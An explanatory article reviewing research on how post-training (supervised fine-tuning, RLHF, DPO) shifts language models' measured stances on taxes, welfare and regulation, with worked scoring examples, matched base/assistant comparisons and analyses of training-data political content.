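# How post-training shifts language models' positions on contested economic policy questions

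## Base models, post-training and how economic stances are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, which gives a *base model*. They then train it further to answer questions and follow requests, which gives the *instruction-tuned model*, or assistant, that the public uses. All of this further training is called *post-training*. Researchers who ask both versions political questions often get different answers, and on taxes, welfare and regulation the assistant's answers are mostly further left.

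One item in the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs for several decades, illustrates the problem. Respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 ("The government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for") to 10 (people should take more responsibility themselves). In an earlier wave catalogued by the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), 19.7% of respondents chose 1, 8% chose 10 and most of the others spread out in between. The survey put the same item to a sample of 2,596 Americans in 2017, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024).

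A base model given only the government statement will continue the document. Such statements often appear in lists, so the model might produce the next survey item, a row of numbers or a newspaper paragraph about the poll. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives a simpler example. After the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model is likely to produce another question, perhaps about Germany, even though it has already learned the answer. An assistant replies to the text instead of continuing it. In *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI assistant, agreed with the government statement and went on to discuss poverty, healthcare, education and a more equitable society.

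### From predicted text to an assistant

*Pre-training* produces the base model. The model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The developer chooses the sources and filters for this text, which was mostly written without language models in mind.

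OLMo 3 is a useful example because its makers publish their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that 90% of the pre-training computation went to 4.05 terabytes of broad, lightly filtered text, mostly from the web, and the remaining 10% went to a cleaner 180-gigabyte selection. Opinions from every side about what government owes people appear throughout such a collection, and nobody has marked any of them as the right answer.

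Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model now sees pairs, an instruction and a good response to it, and learns to imitate the responses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the example response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. This is still next-token prediction, only on very different text, and there is far less of it. OLMo 3's SFT data comes to 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of its main pre-training collection. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions it had never seen.

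The developer chooses the SFT dataset, but other people or models have often written the responses in it. Bhatia and colleagues compare two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, so a model trained on it learns to imitate GPT-3.5. Alpaca is synthetic, and a language model generated both its tasks and its answers. Their makers wanted to teach general helpfulness, but a response about the minimum wage or public housing can still carry a position, which the model imitates along with the format.

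Imitation gives the model no information about which of two passable answers people like better. *Preference optimization* supplies it. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers have the model write several answers to each prompt, between four and nine in Timoneda's account, and human annotators rank them. The developers then train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that answers the annotators liked get high numbers. (For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, this took 33,000 prompts. Timoneda thinks current models use many more.) Finally the assistant writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the assistant's weights towards higher scores. In the notation of Bhatia and colleagues, training minimises

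$$-\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $r$ is the reward. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Without the penalty, the assistant could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It needs a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and it minimises

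$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model equals its own reference, both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer while halving that of the rejected one. The bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The gain comes entirely from widening the gap between the two answers.

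Annotators might compare two answers to the question about government responsibility, one that endorses it and one that sets out both sides. Training then makes the answer they prefer more likely and, to some extent, similar answers on other subjects. The annotators follow codebooks written by the developer, and Timoneda stresses that these contain many judgment calls about values. OpenAI publishes general rules of this kind as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes its own as a "constitution". Developers also replace some human raters with language models, which shifts more of the choice from the annotators to whoever writes the rating model's instructions.

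Many developers add a further stage, *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. The developer chooses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests, and rewards the attempts that succeed, without anyone ranking them. In OLMo 3, this stage comes after DPO. It uses mainly mathematics and code, so Ceron and colleagues left its data out of their political analysis.

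A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before a conversation, for instance to tell the assistant how to handle political questions. It does not change the model's weights, and the developer can rewrite it without any training. Products may also have classifiers that block certain requests and filters that alter an answer before the user sees it. Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell which of these layers, or which training stage, produced a given answer. Evidence about post-training therefore relies heavily on models with downloadable weights, because researchers can ask the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model (a *matched pair*) the same questions without hidden instructions.

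### Contested questions and the economic axis

Bhatia and colleagues call a prompt *value-laden* if answering it requires a judgment about what is fair or worthwhile, and usually a guess about consequences as well. "Should the government raise the top rate of income tax?" is value-laden, whereas "What is the top rate of income tax?" can be answered by looking up the law. They call an answer's position on a value-laden prompt its *stance*: support, neutral or oppose. A *lean* is a consistent tilt of many stances towards one political side, whether or not that tilt is a mistake.

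A question is contested only if people also actually disagree about it, which researchers can check against survey data. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) draws most of its main test from the 500 questions, out of a large pool of American survey items, on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. A similar check is possible with the answers that 192 members of the Swiss national parliament gave to a pre-election questionnaire, which Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. Among members who took a side, only 52.3% were in the majority on whether the state should balance out differences in income and wealth through redistribution, compared with 88.9% on whether digitalization brings more opportunities than risks. A model's answer to the digitalization question is therefore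 weak evidence of whether it leans left or right.

Left and right cover more than economics. The *economic axis* covers redistribution, taxation, regulation, public ownership and markets, while a social or cultural axis covers matters such as crime, abortion, family life and national identity. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich and longer prison sentences would fall in the middle of a single left-right scale, which describes neither opinion. Faulborn and colleagues therefore score the two axes separately, following research on American voters. Two of them sorted every statement by hand, as left or right and as economic or cultural. Their agreement on the two tasks was 0.77 and 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

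Ceron and colleagues divide politics more finely, into eight policy issues. Three are plainly economic: liberal economic policy, an expanded social welfare state, and restrictive financial policy (broadly, tight public budgets). "Liberal" has its European sense here, so *liberal economic policy* means free markets and less state intervention. Readers who assume the American sense will interpret those results as the opposite of what they mean. The economic categories are harder to apply than some others. When two annotators marked which policies web documents supported or opposed, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.70 for liberal economic policy, 0.62 for social welfare and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

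### Where the questions come from

Four kinds of questionnaire supply nearly all the economic items in this literature.

The *Political Compass Test* is a popular online quiz with 62 statements under six themes, each with a fixed set of agree and disagree options. The answers place the respondent on an economic left-right axis and a social libertarian-authoritarian one (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*). One economic statement is that people who are able to work but refuse the chance "should not expect society's support". Faulborn and colleagues criticize the quiz because it was not built as a scientific instrument, but it is so widely used that it is hard to avoid. Its statements are also unbalanced. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, agreement is the right-wing answer to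 36 of them and the left-wing answer to 20, and the other 6 have no political content.

The *World Values Survey* is documented and has collected human answers for decades. Faulborn and colleagues turned its items on political leaning into statements that a model can accept or reject. As a result, the item on government responsibility loses its ten-point scale and the opposing statement at the far end.

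The Cooperative Election Study (CES) is a large survey of American voters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models 46 questions from its 2022 and 2024 waves, each of which surveyed 60,000 people. One question asks whether the government should expand Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, into a single programme that covers everyone. The questions cover government spending in both waves but taxes only in 2024. The models had to answer as if they were American voters, so the scores describe their positions in that role. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge this and also report results without the role.

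*Voting advice applications* are websites that compare a citizen's answers on current policy with those of parties or candidates. Their statements resemble real legislative choices. Ceron and colleagues use 239 such statements from seven European countries. One is about free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreement counts as support for an expanded welfare state. Haller and colleagues use Smartvote, the Swiss service. Its 2023 questionnaire includes questions on a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, a national tax on inheritances above one million francs and stricter capital requirements for banks. It also includes broader statements, such as "In the long term, everyone benefits from a free market economy."

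### Getting an answer out of a base model

An assistant usually replies when given such a statement. A base model may not, so researchers have two main ways to get a reply from it.

One way to measure a model's stance is to let it complete text and then classify the output. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after the question, so that an answer is the natural continuation. They generate five responses to each prompt and have another model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability that each supports, opposes or stays neutral. Faulborn and colleagues combine ten introductory phrases with the original version of each statement, a rewording and a political opposite. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs of each prompt, this produces 88,110 responses. A classifier labels each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers discard labels with a classifier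 confidence below 0.9, which removes about a third of the data. Base models, which often go off topic, lose more data than the others, and their scores have much wider margins of error.

The other way skips the written answer and reads the model's probabilities directly. After a yes-or-no question, the researcher looks up how much probability the model gives to "yes" as the next token and how much to "no", and takes the share

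$$\hat p_{yes} = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the "yes" share of their combined probability is 0.75, regardless of how the remaining 0.60 is distributed. This measure is unreliable when neither word is a likely continuation. Haller and colleagues found that in models without post-training, "yes" and "no" usually fell outside the ten most likely tokens.

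To get yes-or-no answers from base models as well, the researchers show the model 60 policy questions with one Swiss member of parliament's answers, followed by the target question. "Yes" or "no" is then the obvious continuation. Because the 60 answers push the model towards that politician's opinions, the researchers repeat the exercise with each of the other politicians' answers, average the results, and subtract the share of politicians who actually said yes. The difference shows how much the model tends to overestimate or underestimate support for the statement.

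### A stance score, worked through

Faulborn and colleagues turn classified answers into a number as follows. Take the statements that express left-wing positions. Let $A$ be the number of answers that agree with them, $D$ the number that disagree and $N$ the number that stay neutral, leaving out unrelated answers. The tilt on left statements is the share that agrees minus the share that disagrees:

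$$Bias_{left} = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

The same calculation on right-wing statements gives $Bias_{right}$, and the score is

$$Score = \frac{Bias_{right} - Bias_{left}}{2}$$

The score runs from -1, for a model that accepts every left statement and rejects every right one, to 1, for a model that does the reverse. The economic score uses only the economic statements.

As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 left and 100 right statements, and a base model agrees with 45 of each, disagrees with 45 and is neutral on 10. Both tilts are 0, and so is the score. The assistant made from it agrees with 70 of the left statements and disagrees with 20, for a tilt of 0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50. It agrees with 30 of the right statements and disagrees with 60, for a tilt of 0.30 - 0.60 = -0.30. Its score is (-0.30 - 0.50) / 2 = -0.40. Because the base model scored 0, the shift across post-training is also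 -0.40.

Splitting the statements into two groups prevents a tendency to agree with everything from skewing the score. A model that agrees with every statement scores 1 on each group and 0 in total. On the Political Compass Test, which has more right-wing than left-wing statements, a simple count of its answers would have placed it on the right. However, a score of 0 can describe quite different behaviour. The model may evaluate each statement and give balanced answers overall, agree with all of them, answer at random, or never take a position.

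Neutral answers also move the score toward zero. If the assistant in the example took a position half as often but kept the same ratio of agreement to disagreement, its score would halve to -0.20. It would then give 35 answers for and 10 against on the left statements, and 15 for and 30 against on the right ones. Training an assistant to decline more political questions would produce this change without altering the direction of any answer it still gave.

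Other studies use other scores, and their zeros do not mean the same thing.

| Study | What the number is | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Faulborn and colleagues | Tilt on right statements minus tilt on left statements, halved | No net tilt to either side |
| Ceron and colleagues | Average support for one policy issue, from -1 to 1 | Support and opposition cancel out |
| Haller and colleagues | Predicted share of "yes" minus the real share | The model matches the average of Swiss members of parliament |
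| Aldahoul and colleagues | Position on one issue, on a scale fitted to American voters | The model matches the average strong Democrat |

The last row is the easiest to misread because the median voter is not at 0.5 on its scale, where 1 is the average strong Republican. In 2022 the median voter scored 0.25 on government spending, so a model with that score would match the median voter while being closer to strong Democrats than to strong Republicans.

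Most comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions find a shift to the left, and researchers explain it in three ways. The first is that post-training creates the lean through the answers and preferences developers use as training data. The second is that the lean is already in the pre-training text, and post-training changes how clearly and how often the model expresses it. The third is that much of the shift comes from the questionnaires, because a model that has learned to answer questions gives a measurable position where a base model produces noise.

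## The view that post-training creates the lean

On this view, the lean must arise after pre-training, because base models are near the political centre while their assistant versions are to the left. Aldahoul and colleagues state this view most strongly in a chart caption: "Instruction tuning, not pretraining, produces the partisan signature."

The strongest evidence for this view comes from matched pairs, each consisting of a base model and the assistant trained from it. Assistants from different companies differ in size, pre-training text, post-training and hidden instructions, any of which could explain why one is further left. The models in a matched pair have the same size and pre-training, so if the assistant supports a higher minimum wage more often than its base model does, something in post-training changed the answer. When pairs from unrelated developers all shift in the same direction,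 chance is an unlikely explanation.

### The first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, read off the probability that a model gave to each answer option, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their agreement score is the average, over all questions, of

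$$1 - \frac{WD}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $WD$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how many steps along the answer scale one has to move the model's probability to reproduce the group's answers. Suppose a question has four options and everyone in a group chose the first. A model that always picks the second option scores 1 - 1/3 = 0.67, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

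| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's base model agreed most with moderates, while its tuned model, text-davinci-003, agreed most with liberals. The closest income group also changed, from people earning under $30,000 a year to people earning over $100,000. But the tuned model agreed less than the base model with every ideological group. Its agreement with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and its agreement with the very conservative group fell the most. This is partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas liberals disagree with each other.

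Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the workers who had rated answers for InstructGPT. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. This observation is the origin of the popular explanation that assistants pick up the politics of the people who rate them. The researchers were more cautious, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base model. Because the companies' descriptions of their models were incomplete, the base and tuned models are only approximately matched. The questions range from religion to privacy, and there is no separate score for economic ones.

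In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 assistants, ten times each. The assistants averaged -3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from -10 to 10. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the centre on the same tests. However, their answers were often incoherent and their scores were close to those of random answers, so Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive.

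In a more decisive experiment, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 pieces of text from right-leaning magazines, books by writers such as the economist Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 itself had generated. The resulting model scored on the right. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of left-leaning text, including work by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, produced a model that scored on the left. So a modest amount of post-training can set a model's political position when the text is openly political. However, most ordinary post-training data isn't openly political, and the experiment started from a finished assistant, not a base model.

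### Separate economic and cultural scores

Faulborn and colleagues compared models' economic positions separately from their cultural ones. They collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, including four matched pairs: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The other three models are a larger Falcon assistant, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In all three open model families, the base models clustered around zero on both the economic and cultural axes, and the assistants built from them scored to the left. Some base models scored noticeably differently on the two axes, but the assistants were about as far left on economics as on culture. This counts against the view that the lean is a by-product of teaching models not to insult minorities, since such training would most obviously affect cultural questions. Either post-training data also contain economic positions, or training on other subjects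 also shifts models' positions on economics.

The lean was moderate. Even the models furthest to the left scored roughly halfway between the centre and the extreme, and no model was clearly on the right. Larger models scored much like smaller ones from the same family.

Which assistant leans most depends partly on the questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues ranked the models by their answers to the World Values Survey and again by their answers to the Political Compass Test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71 on the economic axis (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) and 0.6 on the cultural axis. The assistants stayed left of centre under different introductory phrases, but the position of a base model could switch between left and right. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt was "Please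 respond to the provided statement." The base model's average therefore doesn't show how much its answers vary, and the measured size of the post-training shift depends on the phrase.

GPT-3.5 scored far to the left and GPT-4 close to the centre, although both had gone through extensive post-training at OpenAI. Faulborn and colleagues read GPT-4's score as political impartiality. The score may also reflect a tendency to avoid answering, since Rozado got no valid answer from GPT-4 in about a third of attempts, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences. Either way, a developer can evidently post-train a model without giving it GPT-3.5's visible lean.

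### Matched pairs on American survey questions

The 2026 version of the paper by Aldahoul and colleagues contains the cleanest test. They gave the CES policy questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3 (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi), Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) and Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba, China). Each version answered each question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers used each version's most common answers to place it on a single scale fitted to the survey's real respondents.

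On this scale, negative numbers are Democratic and positive numbers are Republican. This differs from the same paper's scale for single issues, where 0 marks the average strong Democrat. The average strong Democrat scored -3.06 in 2022 and -2.53 in 2024. With one exception, the base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. After tuning, the three assistants scored around -2.75 in 2022 and between -1.84 and -2.66 in 2024, all near the strong Democrats.

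| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 | Conservative answers, 2022 (base, tuned) | Variance of answers, 2022 (base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 46%, 20% | 1.00, 0.63 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 37%, 20% | 0.97, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points | 26%, 17% | 0.77, 0.57 |

These base models' most common answers agreed more than 85% of the time across the two orders of options, so the models were not answering at random. A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, always chose whichever option came first, so the researchers dropped it.

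Llama is the exception among the base models and doesn't fit the caption well, because it already scored -1.73 on the 2022 questions before any tuning, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong one. Post-training then added a point to that lean. Aldahoul and colleagues are more cautious in their main text than in the caption, concluding that the alignment step either introduced the partisan pattern or substantially amplified it.

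The last column of the table measures consistency. The researchers code every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as -1 and calculate the variance, which is low when most answers fall on one side. The median voter scores 0.79 and the average strong partisan 0.61. The base models were therefore about as mixed in their answers as ordinary voters, or more so, and the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans. The researchers suggest that alignment makes a model's positions more coherent as well as moving them left.

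That second effect is less of an addition than it seems. If $p$ is the share of conservative answers, the variance of answers coded this way is always

$$4p(1-p)$$

The variance score depends only on the share of conservative answers. Llama's base model gave 12 conservative answers to 46 questions, for a score of 4 × 12/46 × 34/46 = 0.77, and the assistant gave 8, for a score of 0.57. Any model that starts near an even split and moves left will therefore score as more consistent, whether or not its positions fit together. A committed libertarian who is conservative on taxes and liberal on abortion could score close to 1, the value for maximum inconsistency. The fall in variance follows from the leftward shift, so it is not separate evidence of a more organised ideology.

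The CES questions also mix government spending and healthcare with abortion, guns and policing, so the 3.4-point shift does not measure a shift on economics alone. The paper's issue-by-issue results cover only finished assistants, not these pairs. Faulborn and colleagues tested older and smaller models, but their results remain the more direct evidence on economic questions.

An earlier comparison also suggests amplification. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had models vote 100 times each between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The assistant versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B chose Biden every time. Their base versions chose him 85, 47 and 100 times. (All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first.)

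Potter and colleagues also asked the models about both candidates' policies on 45 topics and measured how positive the wording of the replies was. When the question asked what the policies were, base models were more positive about Biden's by 0.127 and assistants by 0.184, so about two-thirds of the gap existed before post-training. When the question asked about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 in base models and 0.117 in assistants. The share of the lean that appears to come from post-training can therefore depend on the question. The researchers left open which part of post-training was responsible.

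### A parallel in international politics

If post-training can move a model's views on taxes, it should be able to move other views too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven matched pairs of models from seven developers on short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one scenario, a country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other shoots it down. The model chooses which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. The researchers also swapped the order of the countries. Their main analysis uses the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually switched to the other country when the question was reversed, as it should if the preference is real.

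The results are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country. In English, Qwen 2.5 went from -0.15 on China as a base model to +2.91, or about 18 to 1, as an assistant. The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, all became less favourable to China. Of the other three Chinese models, two became more favourable to China and one, Yi 1.5, became slightly less so. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction that their developer's location would suggest.

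Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's region, which is weak evidence that post-training creates the lean. If each model had moved in a random direction, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), though a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. For the Western models, "towards the developer's region" means only "away from China". Mistral is a French company, but its assistant disfavoured France when prompted in English and favoured it only when prompted in French. Of the four Chinese assistants, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

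Other studies disagree about the role of the developer's country. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all five Chinese assistants leaned towards China on questions about its tensions with the United States, while the five American ones fell on both sides of neutral. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries and found that the bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models. Neither study separates the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. In an older case, tuning apparently reduced a lean. On a measure of bias about disputed territories, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) gives a score of 94.2 for the base model BLOOM and 37.1 for the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ of the same size.

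Aldahoul and colleagues also tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. On international conflicts, post-training moved Qwen towards China and Llama away from it. On American domestic policy, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama both ended up near the strong Democrats. If each developer's national outlook caused the domestic lean, one would expect the models to differ there too. Their agreement suggests a cause that the developers share. This could be similar ideas of a helpful answer, training data copied from the same earlier assistants, or similar pre-training text that post-training brings out in similar ways.

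### From the time of the change to its cause

Comparing a matched pair, a base model and the assistant built from it, shows when the measured stance changed but not which part of post-training changed it. The two models differ by everything the developer added, including example answers, ratings and safety training. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their own results whether the change came from supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization, or whether it was a deliberate political choice or a side effect of training for helpfulness.

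Rozado proposes two ways the lean could arise unintentionally. Annotators' instructions or cultural norms could favour certain answers on non-political subjects, and the model might extend the pattern to politics. Alternatively, developers may have trained their assistants on answers written by ChatGPT, which researchers had already found to lean left. Rozado doubts that this second route explains everything, since all 24 assistants would need to have been trained on enough of ChatGPT's output to determine their politics. Either route would produce the same difference between models before and after post-training, as would a developer deliberately making a model lean left.

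The comparison also leaves open a contribution from pre-training, even where the base model scores exactly zero. Write $S(P,T)$ for the stance of a model with pre-training $P$ and post-training $T$, and $S(P,0)$ for its base version. A matched pair measures

$$S(P,T) - S(P,0)$$

for one particular $P$. Suppose two base models, trained on different text, both score 0, and a developer gives them identical post-training. If both assistants score -0.4, the post-training carries the lean with it. But suppose the first assistant scores -0.4 and the second stays at 0. The difference between them must then come from their pre-training, although nobody could have seen it in the base scores. A researcher who had only the first pair would have blamed post-training in either case. Rozado allows for this possibility: the lean could be a by-product of the pre-training text that becomes visible only after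 fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

The "before" model in these comparisons may not always be a true base model. The published base version of GLM 4, one of the Chinese models in the geopolitical test, had strong preferences between countries, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already mixed instruction data into the earlier training. If so, comparing the two versions shows only part of the effect of training the model to be an assistant.

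The available models also limit the comparison. Most downloadable pairs have between 7 and 13 billion weights, and the largest have around 70 billion. Many are several years old. Leading developers rarely release the base versions of their products, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on the assistants that most people use. GPT-4's position near the centre and the small change in AI21's model show that one company's post-training is a poor guide to another's.

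The evidence supports the narrower claim that post-training moved the measured stance to the left, often by a lot, in most of the model pairs researchers have tested. This held across several developers and questionnaires. Cases where it had little or no leftward effect suggest that the effect depends on the content of post-training. "Creates" is too strong a word for Llama 3.1 and the models in *Hidden Persuaders*, because some of these already leaned left before post-training.

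### Experiments that would settle the cause

Bladon and Bent name staged checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage, as the obvious next step. The makers of the OLMo models publish such copies. Asking every copy the same economic questions would show whether the shift appears during training on example answers or during training on ratings, but not which answers or ratings mattered. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same base model several times and change one ingredient each time. They could, for instance, remove every example that touches on economic policy, or have a politically different group rate the same answers.

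An experiment that separates the effects of post-training from those of pre-training needs at least two base models trained on politically different text and two post-training datasets, tested in all four combinations. If post-training creates the lean, each dataset should move both base models to about the same position. If it brings out a lean that was already there, the two base models should still differ after identical post-training. Both the base and post-trained versions would have to answer the questions reliably, and the economic questions would need their own score. Small open models are cheap enough for such a test. Only the developers have the base versions of the largest models, but they could publish the scores without releasing the models.

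## The view that pre-training supplies the lean and post-training changes its expression

The second explanation of the leftward shift is that a model learns a political pattern from the documents it is trained to predict. Post-training then changes how strongly or clearly the model expresses that pattern, but doesn't supply its direction. This explanation starts from the possibility that two base models learn quite different things from their training text and still both score zero on a questionnaire. It is consistent with most matched pairs moving left.

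A made-up example shows how post-training could turn a faint pattern into a visible lean. Suppose a base model is given a statement calling for stricter regulation of banks and assigns "agree" a probability of 0.55 and "disagree" 0.45. Its stance, agreement minus disagreement, is 0.10, which is easy to mistake for noise. The odds of agreement are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Post-training often concentrates probability on a model's most likely answer, as it did in OpenAI's text-davinci-003. If it raises the odds to the fifth power, they become 2.73. The probability of "agree" is then 0.73 and the stance is 0.46, even if the post-training data contained nothing about banks.

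This can explain the economic lean only if the pre-training text favours left-wing economic positions and models reproduce that slant.

### The politics of the training documents

Ceron and colleagues tested both conditions. The current version of their paper covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families with public pre-training data. Only OLMo 3 also has public data and saved models for the later training stages.

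Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled a sample of documents from each dataset as left, neutral or right. When they disagreed, a left or right label overrode a neutral one, and Gemma 4's label was used if one model chose left and the other right. In the pre-training datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The ratio was 6.28 to 1 in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in its DPO data.

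The classifier's errors don't obviously create the imbalance. On 2,923 news articles from outlets of known leaning, Gemma's left and right labels were correct about 87% of the time. It identified only 50% of the left-leaning articles and 68% of the right-leaning ones, so on news it would tend to understate the left's share. Counting documents by news outlet instead of by content also gave a left-leaning majority, but the list of outlets contains more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. When the researchers corrected for this in an earlier version of the paper, the left's share was between 59% and 65%.

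These ratios also support the rival view that post-training creates the lean, because post-training data are much more one-sided than pre-training data. But post-training data contain little politics. In the data for the previous model, OLMo 2, the classifier marked 5.8% of the documents in the main pre-training collection as left or right, compared with 1.6% of the SFT examples (2,863 left and 242 right, out of 193,447).

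A left-leaning document is also not necessarily about economics. In OLMo 3's pre-training data, a topic about markets, prices, profit and tax was among the 20 most common in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. Topics about gay rights, gender equality and racism showed the opposite pattern. A common topic in the SFT data is stereotypes, respect and inclusive language. The overall ratio counts an example about stereotypes and an example about corporate tax equally, so it is a poor guide to what a model learns about tax.

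### Welfare and free markets

The researchers therefore also classified documents by the policies they support or oppose. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the dataset's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

The analysis excludes neutral documents. Classifying the documents is difficult. On 200 human-labelled documents, the two models the researchers evaluated had a precision of 0.73 for liberal economic policy, so roughly a quarter of the documents they gave that label were misclassified.

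OLMo 3's SFT and DPO data were both significantly more one-sided than the pre-training data in favour of an expanded welfare state. Neither was significantly more one-sided on the other two economic issues, liberal economic policy (free markets) and restrictive financial policy (tight budgets). By contrast, the SFT data were more one-sided on four of the five non-economic issues.

The appendix gives document counts for OLMo 2, whose results Ceron and colleagues describe as very similar. They produce these stances, where a positive number means support for the policy:

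| OLMo 2 training data | Expanded welfare state | Liberal economic policy | Restrictive financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training collection | 0.53 | -0.52 | -0.56 |
| Final pre-training selection | 0.31 | -0.41 | -0.40 |
| SFT data | 0.85 | -0.42 | -0.53 |
| DPO data | 0.78 | -0.55 | -0.78 |

Support for welfare is much higher in the SFT data, at 92% of the documents that take a position, compared with about 77% in the main collection. On free markets, opposition already outweighs support by about three to one in the pre-training text, and the SFT data add no further tilt. Ceron and colleagues describe the opposition to free-market policy as stronger in the pre-training data. That is true when the main collection is compared with the SFT data, but the DPO data are slightly more opposed than either. The SFT figure also comes from only 152 documents, and the appendix tests check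 only whether the post-training data were *more* one-sided, so they can't show that the data were less one-sided. It is safer to conclude that the SFT data were about as opposed to free markets as the pre-training text.

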